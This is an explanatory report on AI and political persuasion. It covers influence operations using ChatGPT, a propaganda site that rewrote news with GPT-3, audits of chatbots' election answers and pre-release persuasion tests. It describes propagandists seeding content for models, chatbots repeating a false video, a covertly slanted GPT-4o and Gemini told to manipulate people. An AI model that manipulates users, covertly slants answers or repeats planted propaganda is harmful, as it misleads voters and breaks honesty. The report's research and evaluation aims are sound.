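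In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow has long used to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators told their superiors some schools had complied and sent back photographs, and that Peruvian and Polish media had then run stories about the events. OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared and that one had drawn a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

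The operators' own reports are unreliable evidence of their success, because they were trying to impress whoever paid them. The Russian group asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that it could take credit for, whether or not it had been involved. The Iranian group used a misleading calculation to measure its impact on social media. OpenAI could not confirm all of the Russian group's claims, which included an attempt to spread fake audio recordings in Bolivia. A Category 5 rating also reflects only where a story spread. A politician's public comment can raise it even if the politician denounces the story, and the rating does not show whether anyone in Latin America thinks less of Ukraine.

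OpenAI's collection of cases is also incomplete because it covers only operations that used ChatGPT and that OpenAI noticed. It would miss a group running a downloadable model on its own computers. Some operators combine tools. In a case OpenAI made public in February 2026, someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the model refused, although the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that such operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so if one company's model refuses, they may just switch to another.

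In these cases the model saved labor and improved the operators' English, but Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* relays OpenAI's view that the methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. That supports Simon and Altay's argument about distribution. It also fits the first half of Goldstein and colleagues' argument, which was about cost, though company reports on banned accounts contain little information about cost.

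### A propaganda site before and after it adopted a model

The Russian-linked website DC Weekly gave researchers an unusual chance to study how using a language model changes a site's output, because the date it began using one is known. The site claimed to be an American news outlet, but all its journalists were invented. Until September 20, 2023, it copied stories almost word for word from other sites, mostly the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, it used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators forgot to delete some notes the model had added to the articles, including one that mentioned GPT-3 and others that described the slant it had been told to apply.

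For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had published before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day. The researchers compared the new rate with the site's busier months, because output had dropped in the two months before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not see the operation's budget or staffing, so more money or staff may explain some of the increase.

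Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical method that estimates what share of each article concerns each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Entropy here measures how much each article mixes topics. It is zero for an article entirely about one topic and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, for one split evenly between two. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper calls almost twice as high, but the increase is about 55%. The measure does not capture variety across a site, so a site whose articles each covered a different single topic would score zero.

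The change in sources is better evidence of greater range. A site that only copies needs originals that already have the slant it wants, so DC Weekly had depended on a few extremely partisan outlets. With a model, it could add the slant to an ordinary news story or one in Russian. Coverage of guns and crime rose sharply, even after the researchers accounted for articles about the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators also had the model score possible source stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

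The researchers tested the articles' quality on a sample of Americans, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it, and analyzed 880 responses. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and people found the site equally credible with either set. So the operation more than doubled its output with no measurable loss of persuasiveness, though the test included only people who were paid to read the articles.

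The study did not measure how many people read the site. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media, including members of the US Congress. That story was one of more than a dozen that the operators had invented and carefully crafted, while the rewritten news seems to have served mainly to make the site look genuine to anyone who clicked on a planted story. This may well have helped, but the study cannot show that the yacht story would have failed without the rewritten news.

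The model may have been most useful after the exposure, when the operation quickly set up several similar sites that posed as news outlets in other American cities. Losing a site to investigators matters less when new ones are easy to fill with articles.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign that wants to use a persuasive chatbot openly has to get people to talk to it. In the 2025 paper that set out the two steps of receiving and accepting a message, Chen and colleagues estimated what that would cost. Their surveys had found that chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive, each raising support for in-state tuition for illegal immigrants by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. The difference in cost therefore came from exposure. Their calculation amounts to this:

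cost per persuaded voter = cost of one exposure / (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)

For videos, the researchers used the price of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals estimated this at about $50 per 1,000 views in 2024, or 5 cents per view. Survey participants have to watch and are told to pay attention, so the researchers assumed that only 1% of the measured effect would remain in real life. That gives $0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100.

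The researchers spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting users to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed at least one message. Including about 5 cents of computing per conversation, the cost was $3.68 per person. They then tried paying people $1 to chat, and also calculated the cost on Prolific, where they had found their survey participants.

| Way of reaching people | Cost of one exposure | Share of the survey effect assumed to survive | Cost per persuaded voter |
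|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Meta advertisement, unpaid chat | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 for chatting | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |

The comparison depends almost entirely on the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect would survive, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used the lowest answer for videos but did not reduce the effect of chatbots. With the median answer, a video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods. Using Google's price range for such advertisements, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views, would lower that cost further.

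These assumptions suit a test of whether chatbots are dangerous, because they favor the chatbot at every step and still give it only a modest advantage. They are a poor basis for telling a campaign that chatbots are cheaper. A conversation that someone chose to have probably keeps more of its effect than an advertisement they sat through while waiting for something else, but it is unlikely to keep all of it. The researchers found that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than people on Prolific. A "persuaded voter" here also means one additional person who supports a tuition policy, which may not change how that person votes.

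Chen and colleagues judged the threat limited mainly because they doubted that a campaign could hold enough conversations. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking with all of them would persuade about 5,500. The paid Meta advertisement reached 8,253 people and produced 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages, a rate of 0.9%. At that rate, an advertisement that reached 130 million adults would persuade about 57,000. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers, which would persuade 21,000, assuming 1% of viewers had a conversation.

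By these figures, the two kinds of advertising persuade nearly the same share of the people who see them, about 0.04% for the chatbot invitation and 0.05% for the video. If videos are really that weak, the chatbot's disadvantage in scale is smaller than the paper suggests. But if 14% of a video's effect remains, the YouTube campaign would persuade about 294,000 people, far more than the chatbot would.

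Newer models have made chatbots somewhat more competitive with video. On the tuition question, those tested in August 2025 moved people about one and a half times as far as a video did. Recruitment costs matter more, since advertising accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68 that each unpaid conversation cost. An assistant that people already use avoids that expense, and at 5 cents a conversation it could persuade someone for about $1 under the same generous assumptions. Only the company that runs the assistant can do this directly, but other people can try to influence what it says.

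### Campaigning for the chatbot's answer

By the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns and influence operations were publishing material specifically so that chatbots would find and repeat it, according to KJZZ's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Marketers call this generative engine optimization, after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting a website to appear higher in search results. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a platform that tracks models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. Its counterpart on the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation, studied which sources models cite most. The center's director said, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

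Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five respondents said they had used AI tools to look for election information. The second question was probably broader, since many people read the AI summary above search results without opening a chatbot. People see these summaries without deciding to consult an AI, which makes the summaries an attractive target for anyone trying to influence the answers.

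Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts. Bode and Groome report an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who classed 5% to 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations as political. Questions such as when an election takes place greatly outnumbered questions about whom to vote for. When reporters from the American broadcaster NPR asked five chatbots for recommendations in New York races, all declined at first. After two or three prompts, all but Gemini listed candidates who matched the political preferences the reporters had described. Such a list could easily decide how someone votes for state comptroller, a race in which many people know neither candidate, though it would not change their politics.

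A group can measure whether a chatbot's answer has become more favorable to its candidate, but it cannot see who reads it. The Iranian operators who counted their articles were in much the same position.

### A false video and the chatbots that repeated it

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual misconduct. The video was probably made with AI, and more than 850,000 people viewed it on its first day, before X suspended the account. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools about the claim. Google's Gemini, the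 AI Overview in Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that by presenting the story as an answer, the tools gave it an authority that no post from an unknown account could have. AI Overview even cited sources, although those pages did not mention the matter. The article also claims that chatbots helped the story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. NewsGuard's test cannot support that claim, because it showed the answers NewsGuard received, not how many voters asked. Anyone who asked whether someone had accused Talarico had probably heard the rumor already, so the answer was more likely to confirm the story than to introduce it.

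The error was also brief. After fact-checkers had debunked the video, the news agency AFP tested the tools again and reported in Arab News that they now cited the fact-checkers. Google said its systems had quickly updated, and Microsoft said little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked. Both explanations are plausible, but a correction a day or two later does not help someone who has already voted.

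### How often assistants get election facts wrong

NewsGuard asked about a falsehood it knew was circulating, which tests whether a tool will repeat it. Other researchers checked answers to ordinary questions about the midterms and reported error rates that differ by a factor of eight.

| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, a company that evaluates models | Eight models on election questions | Almost 40% of answers had at least one factual error |
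| Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit, all questions | Seven chatbots, October 2026 | 5.1% had a clear factual error, and 10.9% a clear error or misleading claim |
| IFPG, questions on how to vote | The same chatbots | 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| Kevin Greene, Princeton University | Questions on when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible | About 5% to 8% of answers were inaccurate |

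The auditors used different models and questions, and probably different standards for what counts as an error. Answer length could also explain much of the gap. If each claim has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, an answer with two claims contains an error about 5% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰). A long answer can therefore fail Forum AI's test over a detail that no voter would act on.

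Some of the errors were serious. Asked about voting in Pennsylvania, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as the last day to request a mail-in ballot, when the real deadline was a week earlier. In another example, which NPR saw, Claude gave deadlines for registering to vote in Michigan that were later than the real ones. A person who trusted either answer could lose their vote even if their opinions stayed the same. Forum AI also found that models attributed invented statements to candidates and officials hundreds of times.

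In IFPG's audit, the choice of chatbot affected accuracy more than the question did. Claude and Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, and a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date. Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of its testing through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG said it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers and was still testing them.

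These audits do not show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed, because that depends on what people would have consulted instead. A neighbor or an old web page can also give the wrong deadline. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, tested six chatbots on common election conspiracy theories, for which the alternative source is often a social media feed. The chatbots refused to endorse the theories, such as the claim that voting machines are rigged, even when the testers challenged them repeatedly. They had settled evidence to draw on for those theories, whereas the Talarico story was a day old.

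### Whether propagandists seed models or fill gaps

One explanation for why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda is that propagandists plant material for models to find. In May 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, asked ChatGPT for statistics on crime by Ukrainians in Poland. ChatGPT relied almost entirely on Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, and cited at least eight of its articles. HotNews.ro's *Site-urile pro-Rusia îi denigrează pe refugiații ucraineni înaintea finalei prezidențiale din Polonia* reports ISD's view that the network seems designed to make such material more visible to search engines and language models.

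The other explanation is that chatbots repeat propaganda when they can find little else. Researchers call this shortage of other sources a data void. Search engines had the same problem in the previous decade, when they returned Kremlin material on subjects that few reliable outlets had covered. The Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 targeted chatbots with the Talarico video or merely benefited from them.

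Both explanations can be true, since planted material works best where nothing competes with it, but they lead to different predictions. If gaps are the main cause, false answers should be concentrated on new or obscure subjects and disappear once reliable coverage exists, as happened in the Talarico case. If seeding is effective by itself, propaganda should also appear in answers on subjects that reliable sources cover well. The Polish case gives some support to the second prediction, because governments usually publish crime statistics, and ChatGPT still linked to Pravda sites after offering to restrict its search to official Polish or reputable Western sources. But a question about crime by one nationality is narrow, and its wording may have matched propaganda more closely than any official table.

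IFPG's results fit the idea of gaps in reliable coverage. When it asked about opponents' attacks on candidates, chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources than for other questions. Partisan sites write at length about such attacks, and careful outlets often ignore them. An intention to seed models is evidence only of use, not of effect, because a network can publish millions of pages for chatbots without changing the answers to questions people actually ask.

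### Forecasts and outcomes in 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 US presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The World Economic Forum called AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat. Later assessments were much less alarming. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation, describes the impact of AI tools in 2024 as underwhelming. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not libertarians, had reached a similar conclusion from elections around the world.

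The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent about $50,000 on AI-generated advertisements in the 2024 cycle and at least $187 million in 2026. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans. One AI-generated advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that celebrated the September 11 attacks. El-Sayed and Talarico both won on November 3, in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted.

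Analysts quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) concluded that the advertisements had made little difference, partly because many were too absurd to believe. They may be right, but election results cannot confirm it because there is no comparison group. A candidate who lost by six points could have gained a point from the advertisements, or lost one because voters found them insulting, and the result would not show which. The advertisements were also mostly videos and altered pictures, so they provide little evidence about how persuasive text is.

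Foreign operations again had trouble finding an audience. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that US intelligence agencies found attempts by Russia, Iran and others to influence voters, but that these appeared minimal overall. The network analysis company Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger used over 1,000 automated accounts to boost its posts on X, which in early October totaled more than 150,000 across those aimed at the United States, Israel and France, but these figures do not measure how many people read them.

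The Talarico video is an exception because it reached 850,000 viewers in a day. Even so, if one in ten of them was a Texas voter and the video changed the vote of one in a hundred of those, it would have changed 850 votes in a state that casts millions. But 850 votes could decide a close race for a smaller office, and there is no time to correct a story that breaks the day before an election.

These assessments came within weeks of the vote, and investigators may yet uncover operations that went unnoticed. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA it was too early to say whether safeguards had worked, because researchers depend on social media companies for the data. Messages in private apps are even harder to track. He is less worried that fakes will change votes than that they will gradually weaken trust in institutions by giving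 people a reason to dismiss real evidence, an effect that election results cannot show.

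## From changed minds to harm to public discourse

Adding up changes in individual opinion can overstate the harm to society, because effects fade, rival campaigns counter them, and most people never see a given message. It can also understate the harm, because persuaded people may influence others, and public debate can be damaged without anyone changing their mind.

### From one conversation to a population

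A rough estimate of the average change across a population multiplies three numbers:

average shift = s × k × r

The average shift across the population is s × k × r, where s is the shift right after a conversation, k is the share of that shift that lasts, and r is the share of the population that has the conversation. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, one third of that lasts, and 2% of the population talks with it. The average shift is then 10 × 1/3 × 0.02, or about 0.07 points. If 40% of the population talks with it, the average is about 1.3 points.

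The chatbot is equally persuasive in both cases. An assistant that people already use could plausibly reach 20 times as many people as a campaign's chatbot, but no chatbot could be 20 times as persuasive as this one, because persuasion is measured on a scale of only 100 points.

Less than a third of the effect may last over longer periods. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 1.9 points remained after five to ten months. With an effect of that size, the average shift across the population would be about 0.04 points if 2% of people were reached and 0.8 points if 40% were. Both estimates assume that everyone would respond like the paid volunteers in the experiments.

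The formula also counts each conversation as additional persuasion, when it may replace persuasion from another source. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration might otherwise have watched a partisan broadcast that changed their views just as much. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the effect on society depends on how AI persuasion compares with what people would otherwise have encountered, and that nobody yet knows how often it displaces other persuasion.

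Repeated conversations can make the shift larger. Suppose the invented chatbot talks with the same person every month, adds 10 points each time, and a third of the total remains by the next conversation. The shift just after each conversation approaches 15 points, of which 5 remain when the next conversation adds another 10. In practice, each conversation would probably add less as the person heard the same arguments again.

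Influence can also spread through other people. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a bot argued for accurate beliefs in a small online network. Participants' beliefs became more accurate, and they also tended to follow people whose views were close to the bot's. A bot that argued for false beliefs might change people's networks in the same way, and averaging individual opinions right after the conversation would not measure that change.

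### Points, votes and rivals

A shift in opinion changes a person's vote only if it crosses the midpoint between opposing and supporting a policy. In the invented example, the people reached have a lasting shift of 3.3 points, which would move someone from 49 to 52.3 and into support but leave someone who started at 20 still opposed. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about 3.3% of the people reached would cross the midpoint. With 2% of the population reached, that is roughly 670 people per million. If opinions were polarized and only a fifth as many people were near the middle, about 130 per million would cross.

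Some of those people will not vote, and others will choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to the policy. But a voter who switches between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

The estimate changes again when rivals use the same tools. If their effects simply subtract, the net shift is:

net shift = k × (s₁ × r₁ − s₂ × r₂)

If opposing sides use equally persuasive chatbots and reach equal numbers of people, the net effect is zero. If both chatbots move people by 10 points but one reaches 40% of the population and the other 30%, the first side gains about 0.33 points. The advantage then goes to the side that can reach more people, as it did before chatbots.

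Chatbots can do harm even when the average change in opinion is zero. If each campaign's chatbot talks mainly with people who already lean its way, the two groups move apart by 6.7 points while the national average stays the same. Both campaigns may also rely on false claims, leaving voters with errors that favor each side about equally.

### Harms that need nobody to be persuaded

Researchers have measured parts of several wider harms, but the final step to an effect on society is mostly inference.

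| Possible harm | What researchers have measured | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| False impressions of consensus | One bot can change beliefs and connections in a small network | Fake accounts make the public misjudge what others think |
| Distrust of true content | Politicians gain support by calling true written reports fake, and reminders about AI fakes slightly reduce trust in news | AI-written text has reduced trust across society |
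| Crowding out of people | AI writes a growing share of social media posts | People speak less, or fewer people hear them |
| Narrowing of views | AI agents can shift the words and ideas a small group settles on | Populations that consult the same models come to think alike |
| Concentrated influence | Companies' models differ in which positions they will argue for | A company has changed public opinion through its model |

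### False impressions of consensus

People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it. This is reasonable when those others reached their views separately. If each of n people makes an estimate with a typical error of σ, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When 20 people form their opinions independently, their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and the error of their average is 22% of one person's. If one operator writes all 20 posts, ρ is 1 and the average is no better than a single opinion. A reader who takes the posts for independent evidence will think their average is more than four times as precise as it is.

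*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators could exploit this with a swarm of AI agents, programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions. The agents would have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, and work across platforms with little human oversight. By planting a claim in communities that rarely agree and liking one another's posts, they could make the claim appear to have support on all sides.

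Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and there is little evidence that anyone has caused them this way. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, although the necessary components are improving quickly.

A few posts from peers may not move people much. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which 391 people read three messages from peers about universal basic income, penalty shootouts or weight-loss drugs. The overall distribution of opinions changed little, and people moved slightly toward balanced positions. A swarm could post far more than three messages, but simulated people would be a poor substitute for real ones in a larger test, because the same paper finds that models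 struggle to imitate how people update their beliefs.

The Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation is a stronger reason for doubt. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, but they argue that human staff limited its speed and scale, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. Cheaper posts alone would not have widened the operation's audience. Their case therefore depends on another prediction, that agents will map social networks and win followers in communities that earlier bots did not reach.

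That may be easier in some countries than others. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* describes Mali as having many competing information sources and few effective gatekeepers, and Ethiopia as a country where digital influence can become part of an organized state strategy.

### Distrust and the liar's dividend

If people know that anyone can fabricate convincing evidence, a guilty politician can claim that real evidence is fake. Researchers call the benefit of making this claim the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that measured it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals involving four politicians, then saw a made-up response attributed to the politician involved.

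Some responses to the scandal stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore. Others blamed political opponents, to rally the politician's supporters. Both kinds of response raised support for the politician when the scandal appeared in text, and helped more than silence or an apology did. They mostly failed when it appeared on video. A fact-check could remove the benefit.

This is good evidence that the tactic works against written reports, but it does not show how much language models contribute. The researchers did not vary how much AI-generated text participants had encountered, and politicians denied newspaper stories long before such text existed. A claim of misinformation was at least as effective as a simple denial, so it is unclear how much the word "fake" adds. The claims also did not generally reduce trust in the media, so a politician can benefit from them without making people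 more distrustful.

Suspicion can fall on ordinary people as well. In the experiment with the accurate bot, 51% of participants in the group with the bot reported meeting one, but so did 22% of the control group, which suggests that some people suspect a machine when talking with a person. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot could discredit real users. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, because discovering a fake campaign can confuse people as much as believing it.

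A field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* complicates the prediction that distrust will drive people away from news. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues randomly gave 17,199 readers one of two picture quizzes. One group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28% of answers right. The other group identified the countries where pictures were taken and got 88% right.

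The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in each outlet the researchers asked about, including the newspaper itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations. Yet these readers visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, their subscription retention rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher, which meant roughly a third fewer cancellations.

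Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all sources less reliable, but a careful newspaper limits the damage better than its competitors. Its relative value can therefore rise even as trust in it falls. The finding may not apply to people who have no trusted newspaper, since about 94% of participants were subscribers and the extra visits came from heavy readers. Because the quiz was a warning about AI pictures, the study did not measure how people respond to false text. The result partly supports Simon and Altay's concern that alarm about AI can itself reduce trust in accurate news.

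### Crowding out human contributions

People have limited time to read, so machine-written posts can displace human ones without convincing anybody. Schroeder and colleagues predict that cheap AI spam could make human conversation harder to find, and that people may withdraw into private groups or stop taking part. Swarms of AI-controlled accounts could speed up this withdrawal by harassing politicians, academics and journalists with abuse that seems to come from thousands of unconnected people. The targets might leave public life before a platform worked out what was happening.

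They also expect that when feeds fill with posts from unknown accounts, users and ranking software may rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame. That would screen out many bots, but also ordinary people with something to say. Public debate would move back toward a few prominent people speaking to everyone else.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite research finding that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. This does not by itself show that AI is displacing human speech. An AI-written post that nobody reads takes no attention away from posts written by people, and some AI-written posts come from people who used a model to express their own views. People with little time or a weak command of the language might not have posted without a model.

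Platforms also have a commercial reason to respond, because they lose money if users leave. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that platforms earn revenue from, and expect companies to keep artificial activity at a level users will tolerate instead of eliminating it. Private groups may offer better conversation but less contact with people who disagree.

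### When many people consult few models

Millions of people who ask the same model may receive similar facts, arguments and wording. Each person might become better informed while the population as a whole considers fewer ideas. People would also tend to pick up the same errors, which would make those errors harder to correct by comparing what they had learned.

The closest experimental evidence comes from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Over 40 rounds, randomly paired group members described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers varied the proportion of AI agents in the group.

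When agents made up a third of a group, they contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. When they made up three quarters, the group's shared concepts came entirely from them. Groups led by people tended to compare the shape to something familiar, such as a sitting rabbit, while groups dominated by agents listed triangles and squares.

Two processes seem to explain this. The agents began with similar descriptions because they had the same training, and they changed their descriptions less than people did. People at first avoided wording they thought came from an AI, but increasingly adopted it as it became the group's norm.

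In the experiment, agreement was 23% lower than in all-human groups when a third of the members were agents, and recovered only when agents were a large majority, so adding agents did not simply make groups more uniform. The result may not apply to political opinions, which people have stronger reasons to defend than a description of a shape. It also may not apply where people use several competing models, because the agents in a group were copies of one model.

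Most people still have sources of political information other than chatbots. In a British survey from July 2024, 54% of respondents had recently used television for political information and 9% had used chatbots (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*). Chatbot use has grown since. The effect on people's views also depends on what they ask for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes 89.5% of users' messages about politics as information seeking, writing or document work. Help with a tax form is unlikely to narrow anyone's views, but selective answers to factual questions could.

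### Influence for those who control the models

Rival campaigns can answer each other, but they would struggle to answer a slant in an assistant that both sides' supporters use. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such an assistant reaches 40% of people and moves them by one point, and that a third of the effect lasts. The lasting shift averages about 0.13 points across the population, the same as from a campaign chatbot that reaches 4% of people and moves them by 10 points, if a third of that effect also lasts. The one-point slant would be much harder to notice, and the company behind the assistant could apply it to many topics.

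Developers can already influence which arguments people hear. For example, GPT-5.2 was unusually resistant to promoting conspiracy theories in tests by Costello and colleagues. But those tests do not show that a company has used this ability to change public opinion, or that customers would stay with a company that tried.

Luettgau and colleagues also covertly instructed GPT-4o to support a randomly chosen side while people used it to research political topics. These users' beliefs in true and false statements changed about as much as those of people who used the ordinary version. People who arrive with their own questions may be harder to steer than people who agree to a debate. But the test could have missed some influence, because shifts toward opposite sides could cancel out in the average.

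### Benefits to public debate

The same trials provide some of the best evidence that chatbots can inform voters. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, had 1,147 British participants research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and others used a search engine. Belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell, by nearly the same amounts in both groups. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users about 20.

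Researching these topics also moved people toward progressive positions, but it did so equally whether they used chatbots or search engines. This counts against the idea that the chatbots added a political slant. The results are also consistent with chatbots and search engines performing equally on knowledge, but they are too uncertain to rule out a difference that the researchers would not have considered negligible.

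In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report similar results from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help and about as much as people who used Google.

If chatbots and search engines are equally good, someone who switches from one to the other saves only a little time. People who ask a chatbot questions they would never have looked up would benefit more, but they are also more exposed to its mistakes, since they may have no other source to compare it with. In the expert persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and whether participants felt it had lied. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. A user's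 sense of being well informed is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has helped.

Models may also help people talk with each other. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) describes an experiment in which a chat assistant suggested ways to reword people's messages in political arguments before they sent them. Users could accept a suggestion, edit their message or keep the original. The assistant improved the quality of the conversations and increased people's commitment to democratic reciprocity, roughly the willingness to give opponents the hearing one expects for oneself. It needed no false identity and did not argue for either side. However, if millions of people used the same assistant, they could come to adopt the wording it suggested, and the company that ran it would decide what counted as a constructive way to disagree.

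## How developers and regulators test for and restrain the risk

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how well it persuades people and whether it will manipulate them when told to. A bad result matters only if the company has decided in advance how to respond. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities that can delay a release, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its equivalent list. A European code of practice now calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess manipulation.

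### People, simulated people and refusals

Manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider tests without people insufficient. But experiments with people are slow, and OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needs automated tests that can keep up with its more frequent model improvements. Experiments with people can also miss the worst cases, because researchers cannot ethically try to harm participants' health or finances. DeepMind's researchers, for example, had to invent the investment funds and food supplements that their chatbot recommended.

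A developer can instead have a second model play the listener, which is fast and puts nobody at risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by July 2025. It counts persuasion as successful if the opinion of a person or another model shifts significantly. The lab places models in a green zone if they are fit for routine use, a yellow zone if they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red zone if they should not be developed or released until they are safer. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none was in the red zone. Newer models tended to have worse safety scores than older ones.

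A model playing a voter may not behave like a real voter, and earlier research found that models imitate changes of opinion poorly. In DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate its listeners. It used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies to real people and 64.5% of its replies to simulated ones. The researchers think the rates probably differ because simulated listeners behave differently in conversation. The instructions could also explain some of the gap, since the researchers were free to prompt Gemini more aggressively when no real people were involved.

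Tests of willingness, such as the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, measure whether a model tries to persuade someone of something harmful, not whether it would succeed. Akbulut and colleagues describe a similar test, PersuSafety, which checks whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and how outside pressure affects their behavior. These tests are inexpensive and can cover topics too dangerous for an experiment. However, a model that passes may still be highly persuasive when a request looks innocent, and someone could train it to stop refusing.

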